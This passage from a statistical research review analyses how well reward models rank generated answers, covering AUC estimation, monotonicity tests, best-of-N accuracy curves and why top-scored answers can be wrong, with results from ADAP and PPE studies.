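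Noise could explain the three low AUCs in coding. A problem with one correct program and a true AUC of 0.865 would have a measured AUC of 0.5 or lower about 6% of the time, assuming the scores of correct and incorrect programs are normally distributed with equal spreads.

### The worst-ranked problems

The search costs that Dughmi and colleagues report also show that at least one math problem had a very low AUC. In math, the robust version of DAP₁, which has to solve every problem on all ten orderings with one budget, had a cost of 5,330. If every math problem had had a correct answer among its 481 highest-scored answers, generating all 512 answers and checking the top 481 would always have worked, at a cost of 512 + 4,810 = 5,322. At least one problem therefore had no correct answer in its top 481. Ties aside, its correct answers outscored at most 30 incorrect ones, so its AUC was at most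 0.06.

The same argument applies to the other pools. The robust budget for coding is 512 generated programs and 359 checks, so on at least one problem the 358 highest-scored programs were all wrong and the AUC was at most 0.30. Dughmi and colleagues report no AUCs for their two other math generators, but the robust costs of 4,661 for Qwen2.5-14B and 5,532 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B imply AUCs of at most 0.19 and 0.02, respectively, on at least one problem each.

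Such a result can still be bad luck, depending on how many correct answers the problem had, and that number is missing here too. If the worst math problem for the main generator had one correct answer, random scores would put it in the bottom 31 places 6% of the time, which is unremarkable among 27 problems. If the problem had three correct answers, random scores would put all three there only about 1 time in 5,000, and the scores would almost certainly be misleading on that problem.

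### Reporting and combining many AUCs

A tester should therefore publish n₁, n₀, the AUC and an interval for every prompt. The tester can get the interval by repeatedly redrawing the correct and incorrect answers separately, with replacement, and recalculating the AUC each time. This method fails when there is only one correct answer, because every redraw contains that same answer and the interval is far too narrow.

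Some researchers instead require a minimum number of correct and incorrect answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tests models on medical exam questions, reports an AUC only when there are at least five of each. It reports none for two GPT-6 models on one exam because they made too few mistakes. A minimum of five excludes the worst cases but doesn't ensure precision, since an AUC based on five correct answers among 512 still has a standard deviation of 0.13. It also removes the hardest prompts, on which a search uses the most compute. Keeping those prompts and showing their wide intervals is more informative.

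To test whether a prompt's AUC is below 0.5, the tester can shuffle the labels many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an AUC as low as the real one or lower. A low AUC is no more likely with monotone scores than with random ones, so a small p-value is evidence against monotonicity.

With many prompts, some p-values will be small by chance. At the usual 5% level, 83 prompts with random scores would produce about four false alarms on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged prompts below 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most 0.05·i/m, and flags the first i prompts. Gui and colleagues use it for 70 combinations of task and reward model, and it works the same way for prompts.

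The correction makes it even harder to learn anything from prompts with one correct answer. For only one of 27 prompts to pass, its p-value must be at most 0.05/27, or 0.00185. A lone correct answer ranked last out of 512 has a p-value of 1/512, or 0.00195, which is slightly too high. A failure to flag any prompt may therefore reflect the pool of answers more than the reward model.

Averaging the AUCs is easier but requires choosing weights. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives every prompt the same weight. *LPDS* (2026), which tests models on variations of the same problem templates, weights each template by its number of correct–incorrect pairs. Suppose two prompts have 512 answers each. One has a single correct answer and an AUC of 0.1, and the other has 50 correct answers and an AUC of 0.8. The equally weighted average is 0.45, and the pair-weighted average is 0.78.

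For pools of equal size, the sampling variance under random scores is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so weighting prompts by their number of pairs reduces noise. But it also gives hard prompts almost no influence. Equal weights are better for judging a search that has to solve every prompt, as long as the interval reflects the extra noise. *Competence, Not Accuracy* calculates such intervals by resampling whole questions.

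### Testing the shape of the success function

All of these methods test whether correct answers tend to outscore incorrect ones. The gap between the ROC curve and its convex hull measures departures from monotonicity itself, and Beare and Moon (2015), in *Nonparametric Tests of Density Ratio Ordering*, turn it into a statistical test. They work with the ordinal dominance curve, which is the ROC curve reflected in a diagonal. In its simplest form, their statistic is

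√(n₁·n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)) × (area under the hull − AUC).

In the pool of eight answers, the area under the hull is 0.80 and the AUC is 0.70, so the gap is 0.10 and the statistic is 0.14. Of the 56 ways to assign the labels, 50 give a gap at least as large, so the falls in the observed success rate at some scores are no evidence that h falls.

Comparing the gap with what random scores produce is a cautious choice. Many score distributions satisfy the assumption, and the test must limit false alarms under all of them. Beare and Moon prove that, in large samples, the gap tends to be largest when correct and incorrect answers have the same score distribution, as they do with an uninformative reward model. A critical value that limits false alarms in that case therefore does so for every monotone reward model. This holds if the test measures the gap by its area or root-mean-square height. An earlier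 paper also recommended the maximum height, but no finite critical value works for that measure in every case.

The drawback is that the test has low power, meaning it often misses real violations. Beare and Shi explain in *An improved bootstrap test of density ratio ordering* that if the true curve bends everywhere, as it does when h rises steadily with the score, the chance of a false alarm tends to zero instead of 5%. Even with samples of up to 500, the test almost never rejects some monotone curves that contain long straight stretches. A curve with a slight dip looks much like one of these, so the test will usually miss the dip.

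This matters most for good reward models. On a typical coding problem, CodeScaler's ROC curve rises steeply and then flattens, so a small reversal among the highest scores would be hard to detect. To fix this, Beare and Shi propose estimating where the curve is straight and simulating the critical value from those parts. In their simulations, this method sometimes greatly increased the test's power.

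When a tester suspects a particular kind of failure, a simpler comparison can be more powerful. For the imaginary reward model that fails at the highest scores, a pool of 512 answers puts about 102 in each score band, and the drop from 70% to 40% correct is about 4.5 standard errors. With 32 answers, the drop is only 1.1 standard errors. If only ten of the 512 answers are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers are distributed as before, it is about 1.3. The tester must choose the bands before seeing the labels, because picking the largest drop and then testing it would produce false alarms.

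Testing a single prompt can therefore establish whether higher scores mean more correct answers only if the pool is large and contains many correct and many incorrect answers. Hard prompts rarely meet this condition, although the guarantee for ADAP also applies to them.

### What ADAP's check establishes

Dughmi and colleagues write that they validated monotonicity for individual prompts as well as on average. But in the appendix that reports the AUCs, they describe the assumption in a weaker form than in their theorem, saying that a reward model is more likely to score correct answers above incorrect ones.

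A high AUC limits how much monotonicity can fail overall. The area between the ROC curve and its hull can't exceed 1 − AUC, so on a coding problem with an AUC of 0.98 it is at most 0.02. But even a small area can include the answers a search checks first. Suppose 50 of 512 programs are correct, five incorrect programs outscore all of them, and every other incorrect program scores lower. The AUC is 0.989, but best-of-512 always returns a wrong program, and a search from the top down needs six checks instead of one to find a correct program.

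The coding AUCs are good evidence that CodeScaler gives ADAP a useful order on most problems. The math AUCs don't show whether the order is useful, useless or reversed on a large minority of problems. Neither set tests whether h ever falls as the score rises.

Gui and colleagues give a real example of why that gap matters. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and scored them with the reward model Tulu-3 8B, without giving it the questions. It ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 58.1% of the time, close to the mean AUC of 0.597 in ADAP's math pool. Yet the highest-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer.

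### Evidence from other kinds of score

ADAP's AUCs can be compared with the within-question AUCs of four confidence scores in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. For GPT-OSS-20B, one of the five models in that study, all four AUCs averaged near 0.5 over three math and science benchmarks. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports similar averages for existing confidence scores, often near 0.5 on harder benchmarks and about 0.7 only on some easier ones. CodeScaler's AUC of 0.865 is high compared with these results, while the math reward model's 0.597 is not unusual.

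*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) measures how well a very different reward separates answers to the same prompt. Over one training run, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave eight answers to each question. A larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimated the probability that it had written each answer itself, and the logarithm of this probability was the reward. On questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the correct ones often had the higher mean reward.

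| Task | Questions on which correct answers had the higher mean reward |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 71.4% |
| GSM8K (math) | 83.0% |
| KodCode (Python programs) | 78.1% |
| Spider (database queries) | 89.5% |

Some of the remaining 10–29% of questions may not be true reversals, because eight answers per question give a noisy comparison. Even if the true AUC were 0.80 on every question, and scores were normally distributed with the same spread for correct and incorrect answers, the incorrect answers would have the higher mean reward on about 13% of questions with one correct answer and 5% of those with four.

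A difference in means is also worse than the AUC for judging a ranking, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and two incorrect answers both have 0.4. The correct answers have the higher mean probability, but the incorrect ones have the higher mean log probability. The AUC is 0.5 on both scales because the order of the answers doesn't change.

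Training changed the small model between its first four answers to a question and its last four, so the eight answers don't quite come from one generator either. On Spider, the average probability for incorrect answers rose from 0.36–0.40 in the first four to 0.47–0.49 in the last four, while for correct answers it stayed near 0.95. The reward became less useful for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones as the model learned to obtain it.

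### Ranking by partial correctness

If every program for a prompt fails, the AUC is undefined, but some programs may pass more tests than others. In the KodCode run, all four programs failed in 951 of 2,000 groups, and in 259 of these they passed different shares of the tests. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* reports that the program that passed more tests had the higher reward in 61.8% of pairs, with a 95% interval of 57.8% to 66.0%.

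*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced two benchmarks for comparing solutions to the same problem, HE-R+ with 164 HumanEval problems and MBPP-R+ with 378 MBPP problems. Each problem has five solutions that pass different shares of an extended test suite, from all of the tests down to few or none. GPT-4o wrote most of the solutions, some after being asked for a partly wrong program. Ficek and colleagues measured how often a reward model gave the best solution the highest score and how often it gave the worst solution the lowest. Random scores would give 20% on each measure. The full rankings are compared using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 for random scores.

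| Reward model | HE-R+: best ranked first | HE-R+: worst ranked last | HE-R+: Spearman | MBPP-R+: best ranked first | MBPP-R+: worst ranked last | MBPP-R+: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3% | 62.8% | 0.65 | 70.9% | 40.5% | 0.52 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4% | 53.5% | 0.68 | 74.9% | 39.2% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 60.4% | 53.7% | 0.61 | 69.6% | 39.4% | 0.53 |
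| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2% | 59.2% | 0.67 | 75.1% | 46.0% | 0.59 |

Only the columns for the best solution matter for whether scores are monotone. The other four solutions each fail at least one test, so the verifier rejects them, and the order among them has no effect on h. A reward model could rank the worst solution second and still satisfy the assumption. So AceCodeRM-32B can be a better choice than AceCodeRM-7B for picking a correct program, even though it ranks the worst solution last less often.

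With one correct and four incorrect solutions, the AUC for a problem is 1 if the reward model ranks the correct solution first and at most 0.75 if it doesn't. AceCodeRM-32B's average AUC on HE-R+ was therefore between 0.77 and 0.94, a range that includes CodeScaler's mean on LiveCodeBench. The comparison is loose, because Ficek and colleagues chose the solutions to cover a wide range of quality instead of sampling them at random from one generator. They also always used the benchmark's reference program as the correct solution, so a reward model could do well by recognising that its style differs from that of GPT-4o's programs. Recognising this difference wouldn't help when a single generator writes all the candidates.

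## When the highest-scored answers are wrong

AUC gives every correct–incorrect pair the same weight, wherever the two answers fall in the ranking. Best-of-N returns only the highest-scored answer, so its accuracy depends mostly on a small region at the top of the ranking. When N is 256, the selected answer is in the top 1% of the generator's answers by score 92% of the time.

Suppose half of a generator's answers to a prompt are correct, and the AUC among the lowest-scored 99% is 0.80. The overall AUC is 0.804 if every answer in the top 1% is correct and 0.784 if every one is wrong. With 512 answers, sampling error in the AUC would be about as large as that difference, but the accuracy of best-of-256 would differ by 92 percentage points between the two cases.

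*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step math solution that reached the wrong answer and did not follow the required format. A reward model still placed it at the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy rise with the number of samples, then fall beyond 400. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a similar rise and fall, measured with a large reward model in place of human judgement. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that more training comparisons raise the achievable gain only slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

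### Best-of-N accuracy as a weighted average

A short calculation explains the role of the top answers. For one prompt with no tied scores, let u be an answer's quantile, the share of the generator's answers that score lower, and let Q(u) be the probability that an answer at quantile u is correct. Q is the success function h plotted against quantile instead of score, so Q never falls if and only if h never falls.

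1. The quantile of a randomly generated answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. An answer at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1).
3. Any of the N answers can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1).
4. A winner at quantile u is correct with probability Q(u).

The accuracy of best-of-N is therefore

V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

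Gui and colleagues base their analysis on this identity and credit the approach to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The identity gives the same number as the ROC formula of Dorner and colleagues, but shows more directly which answers matter. It also holds for a whole benchmark if Q is the rank profile averaged over prompts.

The weight N·u^(N−1) moves towards the top as N grows.

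| Answers sampled | Winner is in the top 10% | Winner is in the top 1% | Winner is in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 512 | nearly 100% | 99% | 40% |

As a rule of thumb, best-of-N depends on the top 1/N of the reward model's ranking, so scoring errors in the top 1% hardly affect best-of-8 but can ruin best-of-512.

### What one more answer adds

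Gui and colleagues also derive the gain from sampling one more answer:

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u).

The integral adds up the rises and falls of Q, each multiplied by u^N·(1 − u), the probability that the highest-scored of the first N answers is below quantile u and the new answer is above it. When that happens, the new answer replaces the earlier one as the highest-scored, and the chance of a correct result changes by the difference in Q between the two answers.

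The weights are never negative, so accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere.

The imaginary reward model that does badly on its highest-scored answers shows how accuracy can start to fall as N grows. From lowest-scored to highest-scored, its five bands have success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 40%, so Q rises by 20 points at each of the quantiles 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and falls by 30 points at 0.8. When N goes from 3 to 4, the three rises add 2.62 points to accuracy and the fall subtracts 3.07, so accuracy peaks at three answers.

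After that peak, accuracy never recovers. Each extra answer shrinks the weight on the rise at 0.6 by 40%, but the weight on the fall at 0.8 by only 20%, so the fall matters more and more. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if Q rises and then falls, V_N has at most one peak, and once an extra answer stops helping, no later one helps. For any Q, the accuracy curve never has more turning points than Q, though it can have fewer, as in the earlier example of four score bands.

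The same theorem holds exactly for a finite pool of answers. If a tester computes best-of-N accuracy by averaging over all subsets of the pool, any decline in that curve comes with a decline in the pool's own rank profile. This is true even when the data are noisy, because both curves use the same labels. But noise can produce a decline in both, so the tester still needs an error estimate to judge whether the decline would appear in new answers.

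### Why a pool says nothing about larger budgets

Suppose two reward models have the same Q everywhere except in the top δ of the ranking. Best-of-N gives different results only when the winner comes from that region, so the two accuracies differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N,

which is never more than N·δ. If the difference is confined to the top 0.1%, it changes the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 3 percentage points, but it can change the accuracy of best-of-1,000 by up to 63.

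A tester with 32 answers per prompt can easily miss such a fault. Gui and colleagues prove that for any pool size K and any curve Q, there is another curve with almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = K whose accuracy eventually returns to the pass rate. A pool of K answers therefore cannot establish that accuracy keeps rising beyond K.

Rare scoring errors could plausibly cause the highest-scored answers to be wrong. Suppose a reward model gives one answer in 100,000 a meaningless score, which is sometimes enormous. A sample of 512 answers has a 99.5% chance of containing no such errors, in which case best-of-512 works normally. With many millions of answers, the highest-scored one would nearly always be one of these errors, and it would be correct no more often than a randomly chosen answer. Halving the error rate would only double the number of answers a developer can sample before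 the problem appears.

ADAP faces the same risk on hard prompts. It keeps doubling the size of its rounds until an answer passes, so a search can easily generate more than the 512 answers in the pools Dughmi and colleagues used for validation.

### Which scoring errors mislead at the top

A simple error model explains why some reward models stay reliable at extreme scores and others don't. Let the score be

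S = R + ε,

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is a random error that doesn't depend on R. An answer with score s is then either a correct one with an error of s − 1 or an incorrect one with the larger error s. If g is the density of the errors and p is the pass rate, the odds that the answer is correct are

p/(1 − p) × g(s − 1)/g(s).

So the success rate at a score of s depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1. The next table gives the success rate at several scores for a pass rate of 50%. In the last row, unlike in the model, incorrect answers have a wider spread of errors than correct ones.

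| Errors | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 75% | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if correct, 2 if incorrect | 67% | 45% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0% |

A wrong answer needs an error of s to reach a score of s, while a correct one needs an error of only s − 1. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error becomes far less likely than the smaller one as s grows, so an answer with an extreme score is almost certainly correct. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, the ratio of the two likelihoods settles at a constant, so accuracy stops rising once the score is fairly high, at a level above the pass rate. Both densities are log-concave, which is the condition given earlier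 for monotone scores.

Student's t has heavy tails, so very large errors are relatively common. An error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about whether the answer is correct. The success rate rises to about 76% at a score of 2.3 and then falls back towards the pass rate. It never drops below the pass rate, because a smaller error is always at least slightly more likely than a larger one.

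When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the best number of samples (N) can be small. Gui and colleagues calculate that, with a pass rate of 50%, accuracy peaks at N = 5 if the errors follow a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, at N = 11 with three degrees and at N = 22 to 24 with five. Making the errors three times as large mainly lowers the peak accuracy and hardly changes the N at which it occurs.

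They also ran simulations with a true reward that varies continuously, drawing 20,000 sets of 512 answers for each setting. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the average true reward of the selected answer rose and then fell as N, the number of answers to choose from, increased. This happened at all six levels of correlation between score and true reward. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, a better reward model delayed and reduced the decline. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true reward.

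With 30 degrees of freedom, the theory also predicts an eventual decline, but the simulation showed none up to N = 512. A tester looking at those curves would have wrongly concluded that more samples always help.

### When wrong answers have the larger errors

The highest-scored answers can be worse than average only if the reward model's errors depend on whether the answer is correct. Independent errors can at most make a high score uninformative. The last row of the table shows the simplest case, the earlier example of two normal distributions with unequal spreads, in which incorrect answers get nearly all of the extreme scores.

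This follows from the formula for the normal density, whose logarithm contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where s is the score and σ is the standard deviation. Raising the average score changes the logarithm only in proportion to s, while raising σ changes it in proportion to s². At high enough scores, the distribution with the larger σ therefore always has the higher density, even if its average is lower.

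In simulations where the worst answers had the largest errors, the reward of the selected answer eventually fell as N grew at four of the six correlation levels. At a correlation of 0.8, the scores ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but the reward peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, it fell by 1.94 standard deviations, leaving the selected answers worse than random ones.

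Gao and colleagues had already noted that independent normal errors could not explain the downturns in their experiments. With such errors, the true reward rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. The downturns therefore had to come from errors that were not normally distributed or that depended on the answer.

A tester with correctness labels can look for these problems by plotting, for each score s, the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above s. As s increases, the curve keeps getting steeper if the errors are normal, becomes straight if they are Laplace, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed. The same plot for correct answers shows whether their tail has the same shape. This method requires many answers per prompt, and Gui and colleagues did not attempt it on PPE, which has 32 per prompt.

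### A race between two maxima

Yano and colleagues offer a complementary explanation for the decline, based on how fast the highest score among correct answers and the highest score among incorrect answers each grow as N increases. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scored correct answer beats the highest-scored incorrect one, a fact they take from *Majority of the Bests* (2025).

Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Ignoring the pass rate, which matters less and less as N grows, the two maxima are about

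μ_c + σ_c·√(2 ln N) and μ_w + σ_w·√(2 ln N).

When N is small, the means decide the race. When N is large, the standard deviations do. If μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c, best-of-N first improves and then gets worse, and its accuracy eventually approaches zero. Setting the two expressions equal gives the point where the incorrect maximum catches up:

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For example, in one of their real pools, the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B scored answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote to GSM8K problems. Correct answers had a mean score of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and incorrect ones had a mean of −4.0 and a variance of 1.4. The means differ by 1.2, and the standard deviations (0.70 and 1.18) differ by 0.48. This gives N* = exp(3.09), or about 22.

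If the scores were exactly normal and the pass rate were 50%, best-of-N would have the following accuracy.

| Answers sampled | 1 | 2 | 7 | 22 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% | 75% | 71% | 59% | 31% | 8% |

The best budget in this example is about seven answers, well below N*, and best-of-N becomes worse than a random pick only at some point between 100 and 1,000 answers. Yano and colleagues present N* as a rough crossover point for the two maxima, not as the exact optimum. The two differ here because the approximation √(2 ln N) is too large when N is small, and because accuracy starts to fall before the maxima are equal.

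N* is also very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the standard deviations in the example differed by 0.40 instead of 0.48, N* would be 90 instead of 22. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, N* is about 5 × 10²¹, far beyond any practical budget.

### Score spreads on the 10,000-answer pools

Yano and colleagues compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers in the "monkey business" pools, which have 10,000 answers per problem. They report averages for six reward models on three combinations of benchmark and generator. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions were for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B on MATH.

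They also counted how often each pattern occurred among individual problems. The third column of the table shows what their theory predicts for normal scores.

| Higher mean | Larger spread | Predicted accuracy as N grows | Share of problem instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Keeps rising | 18.1% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls | 70.8% |
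| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Keeps falling | 9.7% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises | 1.4% |

Taken literally, this means that best-of-N eventually fails on four problems in five, but for the four reward models in the next table, accuracy over all problems was higher with 8,192 answers than with 32. Accuracy fell sharply only on the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, their term for a rise followed by a fall.

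| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The last two columns probably overstate the decline in accuracy. They cover problems chosen because accuracy declined on them, and some of that decline may have been due to chance. At N = 8,192, the estimate for each problem also depends largely on a few of the highest-scored answers in its pool.

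The averages rise despite the 70.8% partly because the predicted decline often starts at an N larger than the pool. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on MATH answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reported means and variances give an N* of about 25,000.

Variance depends on both ends of the score distribution, while best-of-N depends only on the upper end. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail at the bottom than at the top for all six reward models. Much of their extra variance therefore came from answers with very low scores, which best-of-N would never pick.

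The normal distribution was a poor fit in other ways too. When Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored Pythia-12B's answers on MATH, the scores passed a normality test in 41% of cases for correct answers and 9% for incorrect ones. A skewed normal distribution passed in 56% and 41% of cases, respectively. So the larger variance in incorrect answers' scores is a reason to examine the top of the ranking, but it doesn't establish that the top is bad.

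### Tail excess on PPE

Tail excess is the share of a prompt's top-ranked answers that are correct, minus the prompt's pass rate, usually averaged over prompts. If scores are monotone, the top-ranked answers are correct at least as often as the prompt's answers overall, so the true tail excess can't be negative. A clearly negative value therefore means that scores aren't monotone on at least one prompt.

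A positive value does not confirm it. Like top-k coverage, tail excess shows only whether the top answers beat a random pick.

Gui and colleagues computed the tail excess of 13 trained reward models on each of PPE's five benchmarks, for 65 model-benchmark pairs. Each prompt had 32 answers, and they used the four with the highest scores. This top eighth matters most for best-of-8 because the winner comes from it 66% of the time.

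The tail excess was positive in 59 pairs and negative in six. All six were on MBPP+, the set of short Python tasks. In the table, rank accuracy is how often the reward model scores the correct answer higher when comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one. The loss is the drop in accuracy from the best budget to N = 32.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Loss by N = 32 (points) |
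|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

For the last four reward models, sampling a single answer works best, which means ignoring the scores. Sampling 32 programs per task and keeping the one that InternLM2-7B scored highest would have lowered the share of tasks solved by 17.1 percentage points compared with taking the first program.

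These four rank incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not, so their problem isn't confined to the highest scores. Eurus-RM-7B is a better example of a problem at the highest scores. Its rank accuracy is above 50%, and using it to choose between two programs helps slightly, but by N = 32 it has lost 5.9 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). An AUC above 0.5 doesn't reveal this failure.

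One of the six negative results, the −1.4 for Eurus-RM-7B, could be chance when taken alone, because random scores on about 500 tasks would give a tail excess within about one point of zero. It rises to +0.3 when the top eight programs are used instead of the top four, while the other five results stay negative. With the top two, all six stay negative, and one pair on GPQA, the science benchmark, also becomes negative. The results don't depend on how ties are broken, since all six values were negative in each of 200 random tie orders.

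The test can also detect failures outside code. PPE includes a deliberately crude scorer, NaiveVerbosityModel, which had a negative tail excess on all five benchmarks. Trained reward models had no negative values on the four non-coding benchmarks, which is therefore evidence that they don't fail this way there, at least for budgets up to 32.

All 13 reward models date from 2024 or earlier, because PPE appeared in October 2024. The six failures are evidence that a bad top can occur in real reward models, but we can infer little from them about how common it is among current ones. Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models, including three from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on 256 answers per problem from MATH and GSM8K. When they scored each answer together with its question, no reward model showed a statistically supported decline on either benchmark.

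### Tail excess compared with rank accuracy

Tail excess is worth computing only if it adds information beyond a plain measure of ranking quality. Gui and colleagues tested this by comparing how well the two measures predict where capping the number of samples improves accuracy.

They split the prompts for each of the 65 pairs in half. On one half, they measured the tail excess and chose the best cap. On the other, they checked whether that cap beat best-of-32. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 trials. The cap clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

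The AUCs in the next table measure how well each quantity separates those nine trials from the other 121, not how well it ranks answers. Average precision is a stricter summary for rare events, and random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.07.

| Predictor | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 (0.954–0.998) | 0.825 (0.449–0.973) |
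| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 (0.927–0.995) | 0.747 (0.337–0.953) |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 (0.133–0.589) | 0.057 (0.026–0.117) |

Tail excess did slightly better than rank accuracy, but the difference in AUC was 0.012, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.042. The interval for the difference in average precision also includes zero. On PPE, the reward models that did badly on their highest-scored programs also ranked programs badly overall, so either measure would have identified them. Nine positive trials, most from the same few reward models, are too few to show which measure is better.

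The simulated reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but its performance still declined after N = 32, which shows that rank accuracy and tail excess can disagree in principle. Tail excess also has a practical advantage. A tester can compute it for the top 1/N of answers to learn which budgets are at risk, while rank accuracy is a single number for the whole ranking.

The spread of the top scores can be computed without labels, but it did no better than guessing. A long upper tail is harmless if the answers in it are correct, and the scores alone can't show whether they are.

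## Why results differ between coding and math, reward models and generators

ADAP and PPE seem to conflict on whether reward models work better in coding or math. In ADAP, Dughmi and colleagues found that scores ranked answers well in coding (mean AUC 0.865) and poorly in math (0.597). In PPE, Gui and colleagues found six reward models whose top-scored answers were worse than average on coding tasks, but none on math. But the two studies shared no reward model, generator or benchmark.

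| | ADAP, coding | ADAP, math | PPE, coding | PPE, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Medium and hard contest programming | HMMT contests | Short Python tasks (MBPP+) | MATH |
| Reward model | CodeScaler-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, last step | 13 preference models | The same 13 |
| Generator | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Four chat models | The same four |
| Answers per prompt | 512 | 512 | 32 | 32 |

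### What the two designs can separate

Pool size doesn't explain either result, because it is the same for coding and math within each study, and a larger pool makes an AUC less noisy but doesn't change its average. The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict either, because the six failing reward models in PPE had low rank accuracy as well as bad top scores, and ADAP's top-ranked programs were correct far more often than average.

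PPE compares coding and math more cleanly than ADAP because it uses the same reward models and generators for both. MBPP+ must therefore be harder for these reward models because of its tasks, the programs written for them or its tests. In ADAP's experiments, the problems, reward model and generator all differ, so the gap between 0.865 and 0.597 could come from any of them.

Results depend on the reward model. On the same MBPP+ programs, the top-scored answers were better than average for seven of the 13 reward models. The evidence that CodeScaler's success comes from its specialised training is mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with SkyworkRM, the general reward model they started from, on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. At the 1.7B size, training on code raised accuracy on coding pairs only from 72.3% to 73.1%, while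 accuracy on math pairs rose more, from 71.4% to 74.7%.

The type of code may matter too. *Themis* (2026) reports that most reward models do much worse on code from software projects' commits than on contest code, so CodeScaler's result on LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems, may not hold for other code. Separating the effect of the reward model from the effect of the tasks would require scoring PPE's programs with CodeScaler and ADAP's programs with PPE's reward models.

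ADAP's weak math ranking is probably not due to a shortage of correct answers, since the math generator solved 45% of its problems at least once, compared with 25% for the coding generator. SampleAware, the baseline that picks the smallest successful budget in hindsight, generated about 1.5 times as many answers per problem in math as in coding (141 versus 92) but verified about 5 times as many (46 versus 9). This suggests that most of the extra work in math came from correct answers being ranked too low.

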